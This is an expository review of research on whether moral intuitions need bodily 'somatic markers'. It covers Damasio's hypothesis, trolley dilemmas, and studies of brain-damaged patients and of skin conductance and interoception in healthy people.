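# Moral intuition without bodily markers: the alternative routes and the objections to them

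## What a moral intuition is and what a bodily marker is meant to add

A moral intuition is a judgment that an act is right or wrong, reached quickly and without conscious inference. For example, someone hears that a woman slapped her father and immediately thinks she did wrong, without having worked out why. Since the 1990s, some psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed that a bodily marker tags the act as bad before any reasoning begins. The marker is a bodily change, such as a faster heartbeat or slight sweating, or the brain's registration of that change.

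Even if most people's intuitions come about in this way, it does not follow that they have to. Nerve disease can cut off the body's automatic responses, and drugs can dampen them. Computer programs that answer moral questions have no such responses. Whether a person or program can have moral intuitions without these responses, or only something that resembles them from outside, depends partly on facts and partly on what "intuition", "marker" and "without" mean.

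### Two uses of the word "intuition"

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) gives the standard definition in psychology. A moral intuition is the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgement, "including an affective valence (good-bad, like-dislike)", without any awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or inferred a conclusion. Haidt begins with a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story condemn the pair immediately and only then look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding and remember the contraception, then bring up emotional harm and remember that there was none. Many end by saying that they can't explain it, they just know it's wrong. Haidt concludes that people usually reach a moral verdict first and find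 reasons for it afterwards.

A moral verdict can have good grounds, though, even when its origin is hidden from the person making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) reports that the philosopher Daniel Jacobson doubts that people in these studies really lack reasons. Siblings who sleep together take an enormous emotional risk, even if no harm results in the story. People may be responding to that risk before they can put it into words.

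Haidt says that the contrast between intuition and reasoning is not one between emotion and cognition, since he counts both intuition and reasoning as cognition. But his definition of intuition includes affect, meaning feeling or emotion in a broad sense, so an intuition without affect is impossible by definition. In *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology* (2007), he loosened this by describing intuitions as "(usually) affect-laden", which allows exceptions. In a table of contrasts drawn from earlier writers, his 2001 article also lists the intuitive system as "platform dependent", meaning that it depends on the brain and body that house it, whereas reasoning could move to any organism or machine that follows rules. That entry is better read as a widespread assumption than as a finding, and it is roughly the assumption in dispute here.

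Philosophers use the word differently. Kauppinen (2012) explains in *Moral Intuition in Philosophy and Psychology* that they identify intuitions mainly by their role in justification. An intuition is a starting point that needs no further proof, or at least deserves some initial credence, and a moral theory has to account for it or explain it away. W. D. Ross, the classic source, thought it self-evident, like a mathematical axiom, that keeping a promise is right other things being equal. But he added that this is evident only to someone mature who has given the matter enough attention, so an intuition in this sense can take a long time to arrive. Robert Audi allows that it may be a conclusion of reflection, though not of inference, and John Rawls built his method on "considered judgments", which exclude gut reactions. Others hold that an intuition is a state in which an act simply seems wrong,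 and they disagree about whether one has to feel it.

Psychologists define intuition by how a verdict comes about, and philosophers by what it entitles a person to believe. Neither property guarantees the other. Kauppinen points out that people understand ordinary sentences of their own language instantly, by processes they can neither observe nor control, and are nearly always right. Other quick processes produce predictable mistakes. The rest of this report uses "moral intuition" in the psychologists' sense, but without Haidt's requirement of affect. Whether anyone should trust such a verdict is a separate question.

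### Damasio's hypothesis, step by step

The body became part of this debate through research on brain injury. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence, language, working memory and knowledge of social facts were normal, but they planned their days badly, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and lost money and standing. They also showed little emotion when one would expect it. Since no intellectual defect explained the bad decisions, Damasio reasoned that the emotional defect played an important part in them, and he inferred from this how a healthy brain might use emotion to make choices.

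In an invented example, a woman repeats a friend's secret and sees the friend's face fall. Her stomach tightens. On Damasio's account, her vmPFC now stores a link between that kind of situation and that kind of bodily state. The link can set off the feeling again, but it contains neither the feeling itself nor the facts. Some months later she knows another secret and has an eager listener. When she pictures telling it, the link becomes active almost immediately and changes the state of her body through structures such as the amygdala. The somatosensory cortices, which map the state of the body, register the change. The resulting pattern appears alongside her image of telling the secret and marks the option as bad. She drops it before she has compared any pros and cons.

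A person may be conscious of the marker, which then works as an alarm or an incentive. It can also work without her noticing, by biasing what she attends to and what she leans towards. Either way, it leaves her fewer options to reason about. Damasio argued that a person can still choose without the marker, but that the options become almost equal in value. In his view, she then has to work through many possible outcomes by logic alone, which is slow, and she may well ignore what past experience would have taught her.

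The body loop runs from the brain to the body and back. Damasio also proposed an as-if loop, in which the brain's body-mapping areas take on the pattern of a bodily change that has not happened. He suspected that people use the as-if loop more often than the body loop. He called both kinds of marker "somatic" (from the Greek for body) because both concern the body's state.

Damasio wrote about decisions in general, and personal and social ones in particular. He did not offer a theory of right and wrong, so applying his hypothesis to moral intuition takes an extra step. The woman with the secret might keep quiet because telling it would be wrong or because she is afraid of losing another friend, and her stomach could tighten in the same way in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to Haidt. People do not regard everything they dislike as morally wrong,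 so a mechanism that registers dislike explains at most part of a moral verdict.

### Three things "without bodily markers" can mean

Haidt linked moral intuition to the body in his summary of Damasio's work. He wrote that the patients no longer felt the flash of affect that other people feel on hearing the words "slap your father". They had lost the ability to use their bodies, he wrote, or at least to integrate input from the brain areas that map bodily reactions. The qualification matters because these are different losses.

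In the weakest sense, a judgement is made without bodily markers if nothing relevant changes in the body during it. For example, heart rate stays steady and sweating does not increase. Researchers can check this fairly directly, for instance by recording skin conductance, a measure of sweating used as an index of bodily arousal. But a flat reading does not rule out the as-if loop, which would also leave the reading flat.

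In a more demanding sense, the brain does not represent a bodily response either, so neither loop is running. This is much harder to establish, because the brain areas in question map the body all the time and for many purposes. The judgement may still involve emotion, since an act might strike someone as bad, even unpleasantly so, through processes that do not map the body.

Finally, the phrase can mean that the judgement involves no affect at all, bodily or otherwise. Damasio's account shows why people's reports of what they felt are weak evidence for this. He wrote that many everyday decisions involve no conscious feeling, yet a bodily state or its stand-in may have influenced them without reaching attention. A person who sincerely reports feeling nothing may therefore still have had a marker.

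A finding can therefore support one of these claims without bearing on the others. For example, someone whose skin conductance never changes may still feel horror. The following sections specify which meaning is at issue whenever they use a finding.

### The switch, the footbridge and two competing processes

Much of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, test cases in which harming one person would save several. The two best known involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think the bystander should. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it but he will die. Most people think pushing him is wrong.

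The numbers are the same, so philosophers have looked for a principle that separates the cases. One candidate is that pushing uses the stranger as a means, while the man on the side track just happens to be there. But suppose the side track loops back to the five, and only the one man's body would stop the trolley from killing them. Turning the trolley now uses him as a means too, and most people still approve.

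In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and four colleagues (2001) asked instead the psychological question of why people respond differently. They answered that the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch. In each of two experiments, nine people judged 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner. Some dilemmas were "personal", like the footbridge, others were "impersonal", like the switch, and others had no moral content. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that earlier studies had linked with emotion, and less in some regions linked with working memory.

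The samples were small, and activity in a brain region is only indirect evidence of an emotion. The scans also did not measure heartbeat or sweating. If the interpretation is right, affect plays a part in these judgements, but it remains open whether the body does.

This work led to the dual-process theory of moral judgement. On this theory, a case like the footbridge prompts both an automatic emotional response against the harm and controlled reasoning about outcomes, which favours saving the greater number, and the verdict depends on which prevails. Greene, Nystrom and colleagues reported further scans in support in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*. In one of their dilemmas, people must decide whether to smother their own crying baby so that soldiers do not find and kill everyone in hiding. According to Haidt's summary, people answered such cases slowly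 and showed increased activity in a brain region that responds to internal conflict. Those who said yes also showed more activity in a region that he associates with additional processing, enough to override their initial horror.

Defenders of the theory have since given up some of its claims. In the 2001 study, people who approved of the personal harms took longer to answer, apparently because they had to overcome an emotion. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed those data, and Greene (2009) accepted that they had overturned his interpretation, although he defended the theory on other evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, he later conceded that both kinds of judgement involve some emotion. *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) also grants that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. The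 commentary still defends the existence of two distinct processes with conflicting outputs, chiefly on evidence from patients with brain lesions. Critics contest even that claim, for example in the 2025 article *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*.

### Why a utilitarian response is not in itself an error

Researchers call the choice to harm one person in order to save more a utilitarian response, after the moral theory that judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare. *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, a 2023 study, points out that such an answer can agree with a philosophical position without resulting from it. Someone may approve of pushing the stranger because she has counted the lives at stake, or because harming people does not bother her. *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* cites a broader criticism by the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues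 that sacrificial dilemmas cannot measure utilitarianism, since people solve them with common-sense ideas of justice and fairness.

This matters because some patients with vmPFC damage give more utilitarian responses than healthy people do. Concluding that these patients have lost their moral compass along with their markers assumes that pushing the man is wrong, which utilitarians deny. Most people say no to pushing him, but their agreement doesn't show that it is wrong. Greene and his colleagues stated in their 2001 study that they had not shown any act or judgement to be right or wrong.

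The opposite inference is just as hasty. *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014) argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Kauppinen responds to an earlier version of this argument by objecting that reasoning is only as good as its premises. The utilitarian answer relies on the premise that saving more people is better than saving fewer, other things being equal, which itself looks very much like an intuition. If losing a bodily signal makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save five, that shows the signal influences their judgement, but calling the change a decline or an improvement requires a further moral argument.

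We can detect some mistakes without taking sides. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, people preferred it three to one over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When it was described as one in which 400 would die, the preference almost exactly reversed. The outcomes were the same, so at least one of the two preferences must be mistaken, whichever programme is better.

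### What a substitute has to do

A functional substitute is any process that does what a bodily marker does, but by other means. Damasio's account and the cases above suggest four requirements for a substitute, none of which refers to feeling.

The process has to be fast. A marker influences the choice before deliberation and leaves less to deliberate about, so a procedure that works through every outcome would replace intuition rather than produce it.

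The process also has to respond to morally relevant features, which general dislike is too crude to do. It should distinguish a broken promise from an awkward conversation and ignore things that nobody thinks matter morally, such as whether an outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost.

A substitute for a bodily marker has to be able to influence action as well as deliver correct verdicts. Damasio's patients could still produce their knowledge of social conventions in the laboratory, but it did little to help them outside it. Kauppinen gives the opposite example of Huckleberry Finn, who lies to slave-catchers to protect a runaway. His whole upbringing has taught him that this is wrong, but it feels right, and the feeling is enough to move him.

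Finally, a substitute has to be right often enough, over a stated range of cases and by a stated standard. Matching bodily markers on this is not very demanding, because they record what a person's past has paired with comfort or distress. Someone who grew up among people disgusted by harmless strangers will have markers that reflect that disgust. The fair comparison is with the markers ordinary people actually have, including their errors.

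## Moral judgement in patients who have lost the bodily response

If moral intuitions depend on a bodily marker, people who lose their bodily responses should judge differently. Some people lose them because vmPFC damage stops emotional events from triggering them, and others because a nerve disease prevents the body from reacting. Researchers have often given moral dilemmas to patients with vmPFC damage, but apparently not to patients with the nerve disease. The nerve disease patients' results on other tests still affect how we should interpret the dilemma studies.

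### Six patients and fifty scenarios

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reported on six people who had suffered vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain as adults. Their intelligence was normal, but all six had impaired skin conductance responses to pictures of disasters, mutilations and nudes. A psychologist who did not know the hypotheses rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt from interviews and family reports, and judged five of the six severely impaired on all three. The study compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve patients whose brain damage lay outside the regions thought important for emotion.

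Everyone read 50 short scenarios, of which 18 had no moral content, 11 were impersonal and 21 were personal. Each ended with a question that began "Would you" and named an action and its purpose. If emotion helps to produce moral verdicts, the patients should differ from other people only on the personal scenarios. They should answer every scenario normally if emotion only follows a verdict reached in some other way.

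The three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios, but the patients said yes more often to the personal ones. In Koenigs and colleagues' analysis, the patients' odds of saying yes (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 2.81 times those of the healthy group and 3.30 times those of the other brain-damaged group, so brain damage in general does not explain the effect.

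The researchers then divided the personal scenarios into eight low-conflict and 13 high-conflict cases. Almost everyone in the comparison groups said no to the low-conflict cases, such as abandoning your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. They disagreed among themselves on the high-conflict cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. In the high-conflict cases, the odds ratios rose to 4.70 against the healthy group and 5.38 against the other patients. If a healthy person were equally likely to say yes or no, a ratio of 4.70 would put a patient's chance of saying yes at about 82%. These figures are imprecise because there were only six patients, and the comparison with the healthy group was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the difference was in the same direction in all 13 cases.

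On the eight low-conflict scenarios, all six patients rejected the proposed action every time. Healthy raters had found these actions just as emotionally charged as the high-conflict ones. If people needed a normal bodily response to reject an emotionally charged harm, the patients should have judged both kinds of scenario abnormally. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on two explicit norms, against harming people and in favour of saving more of them, which clash only in the high-conflict scenarios.

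The perfect scores are limited evidence, though. There is no serious moral reason to abandon the baby, so even a badly weakened aversion would be enough to make a patient refuse. The patients may also have reasoned their way to the answer instead of reaching it by intuition, and the response times in the paper don't rule this out because they come from the healthy group. Finally, "Would you" is a question about choice, and a person may expect to do something they think is wrong.

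Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007), in *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found much the same pattern when they compared seven patients with twelve healthy people. The patients accepted personal violations more often and more quickly than the healthy group. Their speed fits poorly with Damasio's expectation that people without markers would work slowly through outcomes by logic. In these dilemmas, the damage seems to have removed something that slows other people down.

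More widespread brain disease can also disturb judgements in the easy cases. The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys frontal and temporal regions and changes a person's social behaviour. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients with this disease approved of more harm even in low-conflict personal cases, and that these answers correlated with their performance in recognising emotions in faces. A 2026 review, *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, describes the low-conflict deficit as especially pronounced across the studies it covers. So correctly judging that it is wrong to abandon the baby depends on something that brain disease can destroy. But this dementia damages several regions and impairs people's understanding of what others intend, so its effects can't show that the judgement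 depends on a bodily signal.

### Sweating before a yes

Koenigs and colleagues had measured skin conductance while patients looked at pictures, in a separate session from the dilemmas. In *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (2010), Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues recorded it while people considered the dilemmas. They compared eight patients with vmPFC damage, seven patients with damage elsewhere and 18 healthy people. Participants saw each scenario for 45 seconds before being asked whether the action was appropriate. The vmPFC patients approved 59% of the personal violations, against 32% for the healthy group and 30% for the other patients.

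In both comparison groups, skin conductance was higher before people approved a personal violation than before they rejected one. In the vmPFC patients, it did not differ between the two. Among the healthy participants, the larger this difference, the less often they approved, with a correlation of −0.64. Moretto and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC helps people anticipate how it would feel to commit such an act.

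The bodily response was strongest just before people said yes to pushing the stranger. This is a little odd for an alarm signal, which one might expect to be strongest before people say no. Perhaps people feel most strongly how bad it would be to push the stranger once they seriously consider doing it, and those with the strongest feelings rarely go ahead. That would explain both the timing and the correlation.

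The sweating could also have reflected effort. Skin conductance rises before mentally demanding actions too, and the healthy participants took longer to approve personal violations (about 5.0 seconds after the question appeared) than to reject them (3.6 seconds). On this reading, they sweated because they were struggling against an aversion, and the vmPFC patients stayed calm because they didn't have that aversion. Either way, the patients lacked something that normally makes people resist the harm. We can't tell from the recording whether the bodily response produced that resistance or merely accompanied it.

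A study of a larger group of patients shows in more detail which verdicts survive. In 2025, Starita, Degni and colleagues, in *Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution in the Knobe effect*, asked 11 patients with vmPFC damage and 23 healthy people to rate 20 scenarios in which someone's action had a side effect. The side effects were good or bad and varied in seriousness. In one scenario a man's gadget killed babies, and in another the release of documents ruined a friend's reputation. The patients had fewer bursts of skin conductance while reading, averaging 0.33 per ten seconds against 0.61 in the healthy group.

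The patients still rated the harmful side effects as wrong. On a scale from 0 (not at all morally acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable), they gave harmful effects an average of 2.73 and the healthy group gave them 1.96, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the patients' ratings barely changed with the severity of the harm. Healthy people gave the severe harms 1.17 and the milder ones 2.75, while the patients gave them 2.53 and 2.93. When Starita and colleagues asked how negative or positive each scenario was, the patients' ratings followed severity much as other people's did, so they could see that some outcomes were worse than others.

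The skin conductance data fit poorly with the idea that the bodily response supplies this sense of proportion. The patients' clearest shortfall was in the milder scenarios, and in the severe ones they did not differ significantly from healthy people. Across both groups together, people with more bursts did judge severe harms more harshly, but the correlation was modest, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of correlations they tested.

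The same patients were less biased than other people in one respect: they did not show the Knobe effect. Most people call a side effect more intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful, even if the person responsible aimed at neither. The absence of this bias doesn't mean that the patients are better judges of intention in general. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) identified a deficit in judging intent. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, such patients judge mostly by outcomes and so misjudge attempted and accidental harms.

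### When the nerves fail

Pure autonomic failure damages the peripheral nerves that carry the brain's automatic commands to the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands. Someone with the disease can face a frightening or shameful situation without the usual bodily response, even though the vmPFC is undamaged. These patients therefore provide a cleaner test of a theory that places the marker in the body than people with brain damage do.

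*Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) compared such patients with healthy people on several tasks, including the Iowa Gambling Task. In this task, people draw cards from decks and have to learn that the decks with large immediate wins lose money in the long run. Patients with vmPFC damage do badly at it and lack the rise in skin conductance that other people show before a risky draw. Damasio's group took this as major support for the somatic marker hypothesis.

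The patients with autonomic failure performed normally on a gambling task, recognised emotional expressions, worked out what other people were thinking and passed tests of social cognition. They scored worse only on a task that required them to attribute emotions. The researchers found no sign that any particular emotion was responsible and wrote that the deficit needed further validation.

So people can make advantageous choices and understand others without a bodily response at the time. If the gambling deficit after vmPFC damage came simply from the missing sweat response, the patients with autonomic failure should have shown it too. The researchers think these patients could rely on long-established habits of behaviour, perhaps with help from the as-if loop.

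Pure autonomic failure does affect brain activity and emotion. In *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001), researchers scanned patients with the disease and found unusual activity in part of the brainstem whatever the patients were doing. Activity in the cingulate and medial parietal cortices differed from normal only in some conditions. The researchers also reported subtle impairments of emotional responses. Losing the body's reactions seems to dull emotion a little, far less than vmPFC damage does.

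None of these tasks was a moral dilemma. Recognising a frightened face is not the same as judging that it would be wrong to frighten someone, and normal gambling is little guide to how these patients would judge the footbridge case. No one appears to have given them sacrificial dilemmas since. If they rejected the footbridge push as often as other people, the body loop could hardly be necessary for that verdict. If they approved it as often as people with vmPFC damage do, that would be much better evidence for a bodily signal than any brain lesion can give.

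### Losing the signal early or late

Pure autonomic failure begins in middle age, and the patients studied by Koenigs and colleagues were injured as adults, so both groups grew up with ordinary bodily responses. Their normal judgements are therefore compatible with the view that children need bodily markers to acquire moral intuitions, but adults can keep using those intuitions after losing the markers.

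Studies of people with early brain damage give this view some support. In 1999, Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had had prefrontal damage since infancy. Like people injured later, they treated others badly despite normal basic intelligence. But they also reasoned poorly about moral and social problems, whereas people injured as adults usually still know the norms they break. Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) used moral scenarios to compare patients with early damage and patients injured as adults. Those with early damage were more willing than other people to approve of breaking rules or hurting someone for their own benefit. Those injured as adults rejected such acts at a normal rate, as the six patients had in the low-conflict cases.

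The vmPFC seems to help a child learn which acts are wrong, and much of that knowledge seems to survive if the region is damaged in adulthood. This would explain why early damage destroys the easy verdicts but adult damage does not. Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues (2013), in *The neurobiology of moral sense*, tentatively describe the vmPFC as the main integrating centre of an innate morality. This popular view cannot explain the difference on its own, because adult damage should then destroy the easy verdicts too.

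Cases of early vmPFC damage do not show whether children learn morality through bodily signals. The damage might prevent a child from learning from punishment by any route, bodily or not. It may also strain the child's relations with parents and friends, from whom children learn much of their morality. There are also very few such patients. Isolating the role of the body would require studying people who have lacked automatic bodily responses since early childhood but have healthy frontal lobes.

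### What else the damage removes

Patients with vmPFC damage lose their bodily responses, and their moral verdicts change. This is used to argue that the responses influenced the verdicts, but the vmPFC has other functions, and losing any of those might have changed the verdicts instead.

One proposal is that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) combines different considerations into an overall value. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, describe a brain-imaging experiment that led Shenhav and Greene to this conclusion. People judged how upsetting the options in a dilemma were, how much good they would do, or which was more acceptable overall, and the vmPFC was most active during the overall judgement. On this view, a patient with vmPFC damage might have a normal aversion to pushing the stranger but be unable to weigh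 it against the five lives.

Hu and Jiang object that if the vmPFC only combined signals that arise elsewhere, then after damage the aversion from the amygdala would act on the verdict directly, and patients would refuse to push more often than healthy people. In fact they refuse less often, and they also lack the usual skin conductance response. But the objection assumes that the aversion can reach the decision without passing through the vmPFC. If it cannot, damage would cut it off, and patients would decide by counting lives. That would explain their verdicts, but not the missing skin response.

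Hu and Jiang propose that the vmPFC regulates emotion in two steps. It first checks an option against a general principle, such as not killing innocent people, and works with the amygdala to produce an aversion to it. It then re-evaluates the aversion in light of the situation, for example the five people on the track, and may weaken it. On their view, damage to the vmPFC prevents the aversion from arising.

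Hu and Jiang use the second step to explain a result that has puzzled researchers since 2007. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, apparently out of anger, although accepting would leave them better off. The review *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that altered emotional responsiveness is too simple an explanation, since the same kind of patient seems to have too little emotion in the dilemmas and too much in the game. According to Hu and Jiang, an unfair offer makes everyone angry, and healthy people use the vmPFC to calm the anger by thinking of the money. This explanation works only if the anger can arise without the vmPFC while the aversion to killing cannot. They attribute the difference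 to the aversion's dependence on a principle, but that claim needs independent evidence.

Koenigs and colleagues explain the contrast differently. They argue that the damage blunts social emotions such as compassion and guilt but leaves people short-tempered when someone provokes them directly. They add that the game involves the patients' own interests in a real situation, whereas the dilemmas concern imaginary strangers. This explanation is plausible, but it narrows their original claim considerably. On this account, the patients lack concern for others, and a weak sweat response is one of several signs of that.

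### Patients with more arousal than usual

If less bodily arousal goes with more approval of harm, people with more arousal should approve of harm less. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) reported a result of this kind in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*. The hippocampus is best known for its role in memory, but people also need it to picture scenes they have never witnessed. Five men whose hippocampi had both shrunk after brain inflammation and 11 healthy men responded to the 50 scenarios from the 2007 study.

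The patients approved 33.8% of the high-conflict harms, compared with 65.0% for the healthy men. The two groups did not differ on the other scenarios. The patients had higher skin conductance than the healthy men, and afterwards they mostly explained their refusals by a gut feeling that harming anyone was wrong. This pattern appears to be the opposite of the one seen after vmPFC damage, and it seems to be what a theory of bodily markers would predict.

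The patients' arousal was high in every kind of scenario, including when they were deciding how many bushels of turnips to harvest and in the impersonal dilemmas, where their verdicts were normal. So extra arousal alone does not make people reject a harmful act. At most, it strengthens an objection that the act has already provoked.

McCormick and colleagues think the loss of imagery explains the verdicts. The healthy men said they pictured the high-conflict scenes in detail, and many described an initial horror that they then weighed against the lives they could save. The patients rarely pictured these scenes, so perhaps they couldn't imagine the rescue vividly enough to overcome their first reaction. Patients with vmPFC damage also have trouble imagining scenes, but McCormick and colleagues suggest that they lack the aversion too and have only the number of survivors to go on. If so, their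 verdicts change partly because of impaired imagination, and not only because they have lost the bodily response.

The comparison between the two kinds of patient is also less striking than it looks. McCormick and colleagues put the approval rate of the six vmPFC patients at 70.5%, barely above that of their own healthy men. The odds ratio of 4.70 implies that the healthy Americans in the 2007 study approved roughly a third of the high-conflict harms, about as many as the British patients did. Normal approval rates evidently vary a good deal between samples, so only the comparisons within each study carry much weight.

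The hippocampal result may not be stable. Craver and colleagues, also in 2016, found no such reluctance to harm in patients whose damage extended beyond the hippocampus. McCormick and colleagues point out that Craver's group asked what was morally acceptable, while they asked what the person would do, which may stir more emotion. If this difference in wording explains the results, hippocampal damage may change what people can imagine themselves doing more than what they think is wrong. The effect of vmPFC damage does not seem to depend on the wording, since it appeared both when Koenigs and colleagues asked "Would you" and when Moretto and colleagues asked whether the act was appropriate.

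## Moral judgement when bodily arousal is measured or altered in healthy people

Brain damage removes several abilities at once, so it helps to study healthy people whose bodily responses differ in strength. Some people sweat more than others over the same dilemma, and a drug can temporarily weaken a person's response. If refusing to push the stranger off the footbridge depends on a bodily marker, people should refuse less often when their bodily response is weaker.

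### Skin conductance in a hundred students

Fagan, Kofler and colleagues (2020), in *Somatic Marker Production Deficits Do Not Explain the Relationship between Psychopathic Traits*, tested this on 100 students at Brooklyn College. Each student read 15 scenarios: four with no moral content, four impersonal and seven personal. Each scenario stayed on screen for 45 seconds before a yes-or-no question appeared. The researchers averaged each student's skin conductance over those 45 seconds and subtracted the average for the 15 seconds before the scenario.

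Students with lower scores on this skin conductance measure approved of personal harms more often. The correlation was −0.27, so differences in skin conductance account for about 7% of the variation in how often students approved. In the impersonal dilemmas, the correlation was close to zero. A theory of bodily markers predicts this pattern, but the effect is small.

The measure also may not have detected an alarm response. On average, the students' skin conductance fell while they read, and it fell slightly further in the personal dilemmas than in the impersonal ones. A high score therefore usually meant that a student's conductance had fallen less than other students'. The averages show no sign of an alarm response, although the general decline in conductance as people settle down to read could hide a small one.

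Fagan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether weak bodily responses explain why people with more psychopathic traits give more utilitarian responses. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about callous and manipulative attitudes said yes to personal harms more often (a correlation of 0.31). But these attitudes were almost unrelated to skin conductance, so a weak skin response could not explain their answers. The researchers calculated that the data were between four and five times as likely if skin conductance played no part in the link as if it played one. It seems people can have little objection to harming someone while their bodies respond much as other people's do.

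The sample was large enough to detect medium or large effects but not small ones, and few students are likely to have extreme psychopathic traits. Saying yes always meant acting, so a person who simply prefers acting to not acting would look utilitarian. The students approved 51% of the personal harms but only 39% of the impersonal ones, which reverses the usual pattern. The choice of scenarios may be partly responsible, since one asked whether the student would put false information on a résumé, which doesn't save anyone.

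Tamura, Kobayashi and Ohira (2022), in *Interoceptive Accuracy Did Not Affect Moral Decision-Making, but Affect Regret Rating*, found no such link. They gave six dilemmas to 33 female students, recorded their skin conductance and tested their interoception (the sensing of the body's internal state) by asking them to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. Neither measure predicted their choices in any dilemma. A sample of about 30 has only around a 30% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as −0.27, so this finding doesn't contradict the earlier result.

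In a scenario about a bus, accurate counters who chose to sacrifice someone expected to regret it more than less accurate counters did, and accurate counters who refused decided faster. The other scenarios mostly showed neither pattern, so these findings may be due to chance. If they hold up, bodily awareness may affect how a decision feels without changing the decision.

### The brain's response to each heartbeat

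The brain's response to each heartbeat can vary in strength even when the heart rate is steady. Cui and Nakano (2024), in *Interoceptive Brain Processing Influences Moral Decision Making*, measured this response in 27 students at Osaka University, who answered 36 dilemmas with electrodes on their scalps and chests. The researchers averaged the brain activity around hundreds of heartbeats so that activity unrelated to the heart cancelled out, leaving a signal called the heartbeat-evoked potential. They expected this signal to be larger in personal dilemmas than in impersonal ones, and larger when people refused to sacrifice someone than when they agreed.

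Only the second prediction was correct. The response did not differ between personal and impersonal dilemmas, although the students agreed to 59% of the personal sacrifices and 73% of the impersonal ones. The response was larger when they went on to refuse a sacrifice, both while they read the scenario and while they chose an answer. This comparison covered 25 students, because the other two almost never refused.

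The students' heart rates were about 71 or 72 beats a minute whichever way they decided. A researcher who had recorded only heart rate would have concluded that the body played no part in their decisions.

It is less certain whether the brain's response was working as a marker. The difference during reading appeared 110 to 172 milliseconds after the heartbeat, over the centre and back of the head, while the difference during the decision appeared at 314 to 404 milliseconds, over the right side. Students who showed a large difference at one stage did not tend to show a large one at the other, which is hard to explain if both reflect the same gut feeling. The difference during reading also came earlier than the 200 to 600 milliseconds that Cui and Nakano give as typical for this signal.

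Cui and Nakano concede that they established only a correlation, despite the word "influences" in their title. The students might have refused because their brains registered their hearts more strongly. But the verdict, or the beginnings of it, might instead have produced the signal, since someone who already finds the sacrifice appalling halfway through the scenario may become more aware of her body.

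### Bodily awareness and agreement with the majority

In 2025, JuYoung Kim and Hackjin Kim of Korea University studied how often people give the same answers to moral dilemmas as most other participants. *Your bodily awareness guides your morality, new neuroscience study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes their two experiments. In the first, 74 students answered 48 dilemmas, filled in a questionnaire about their awareness of bodily sensations, and had their brains scanned at rest. In the second, 30 other students answered the same dilemmas and later counted their heartbeats while sensors recorded the actual number.

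The more accurate counters agreed with the majority more often. According to Live Science's *Your moral compass is tied to how in tune you are*, this was true whether the majority favoured or opposed the sacrifice. The link was stronger in dilemmas that divided the participants.

The larger experiment gives weaker support than the headlines suggest. Dolan reports no statistically robust direct correlation between the questionnaire scores and agreement, but the researchers did find an indirect connection. Students who reported more bodily awareness tended to spend more of their scan time in a state with high activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. Those who spent more time in that state tended to spend less in a second state, with low activity in the precuneus, a region involved in thinking about oneself. Less time in the second state was associated with more agreement. Since the students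 weren't judging anything in the scanner, the scans can't show what their brains did with bodily signals during a dilemma. Nakano, who was not involved in the research, made the same point to Live Science.

Hackjin Kim's explanation is that conflict with other people uses energy, so a brain that monitors its body well should learn what others expect and avoid conflict. He distinguishes this from conformity, since nobody told the students how others had answered, and he cites other research in which people with high bodily sensitivity were less easily swayed by a group. On his account, a bodily marker would mainly warn people that others will disapprove.

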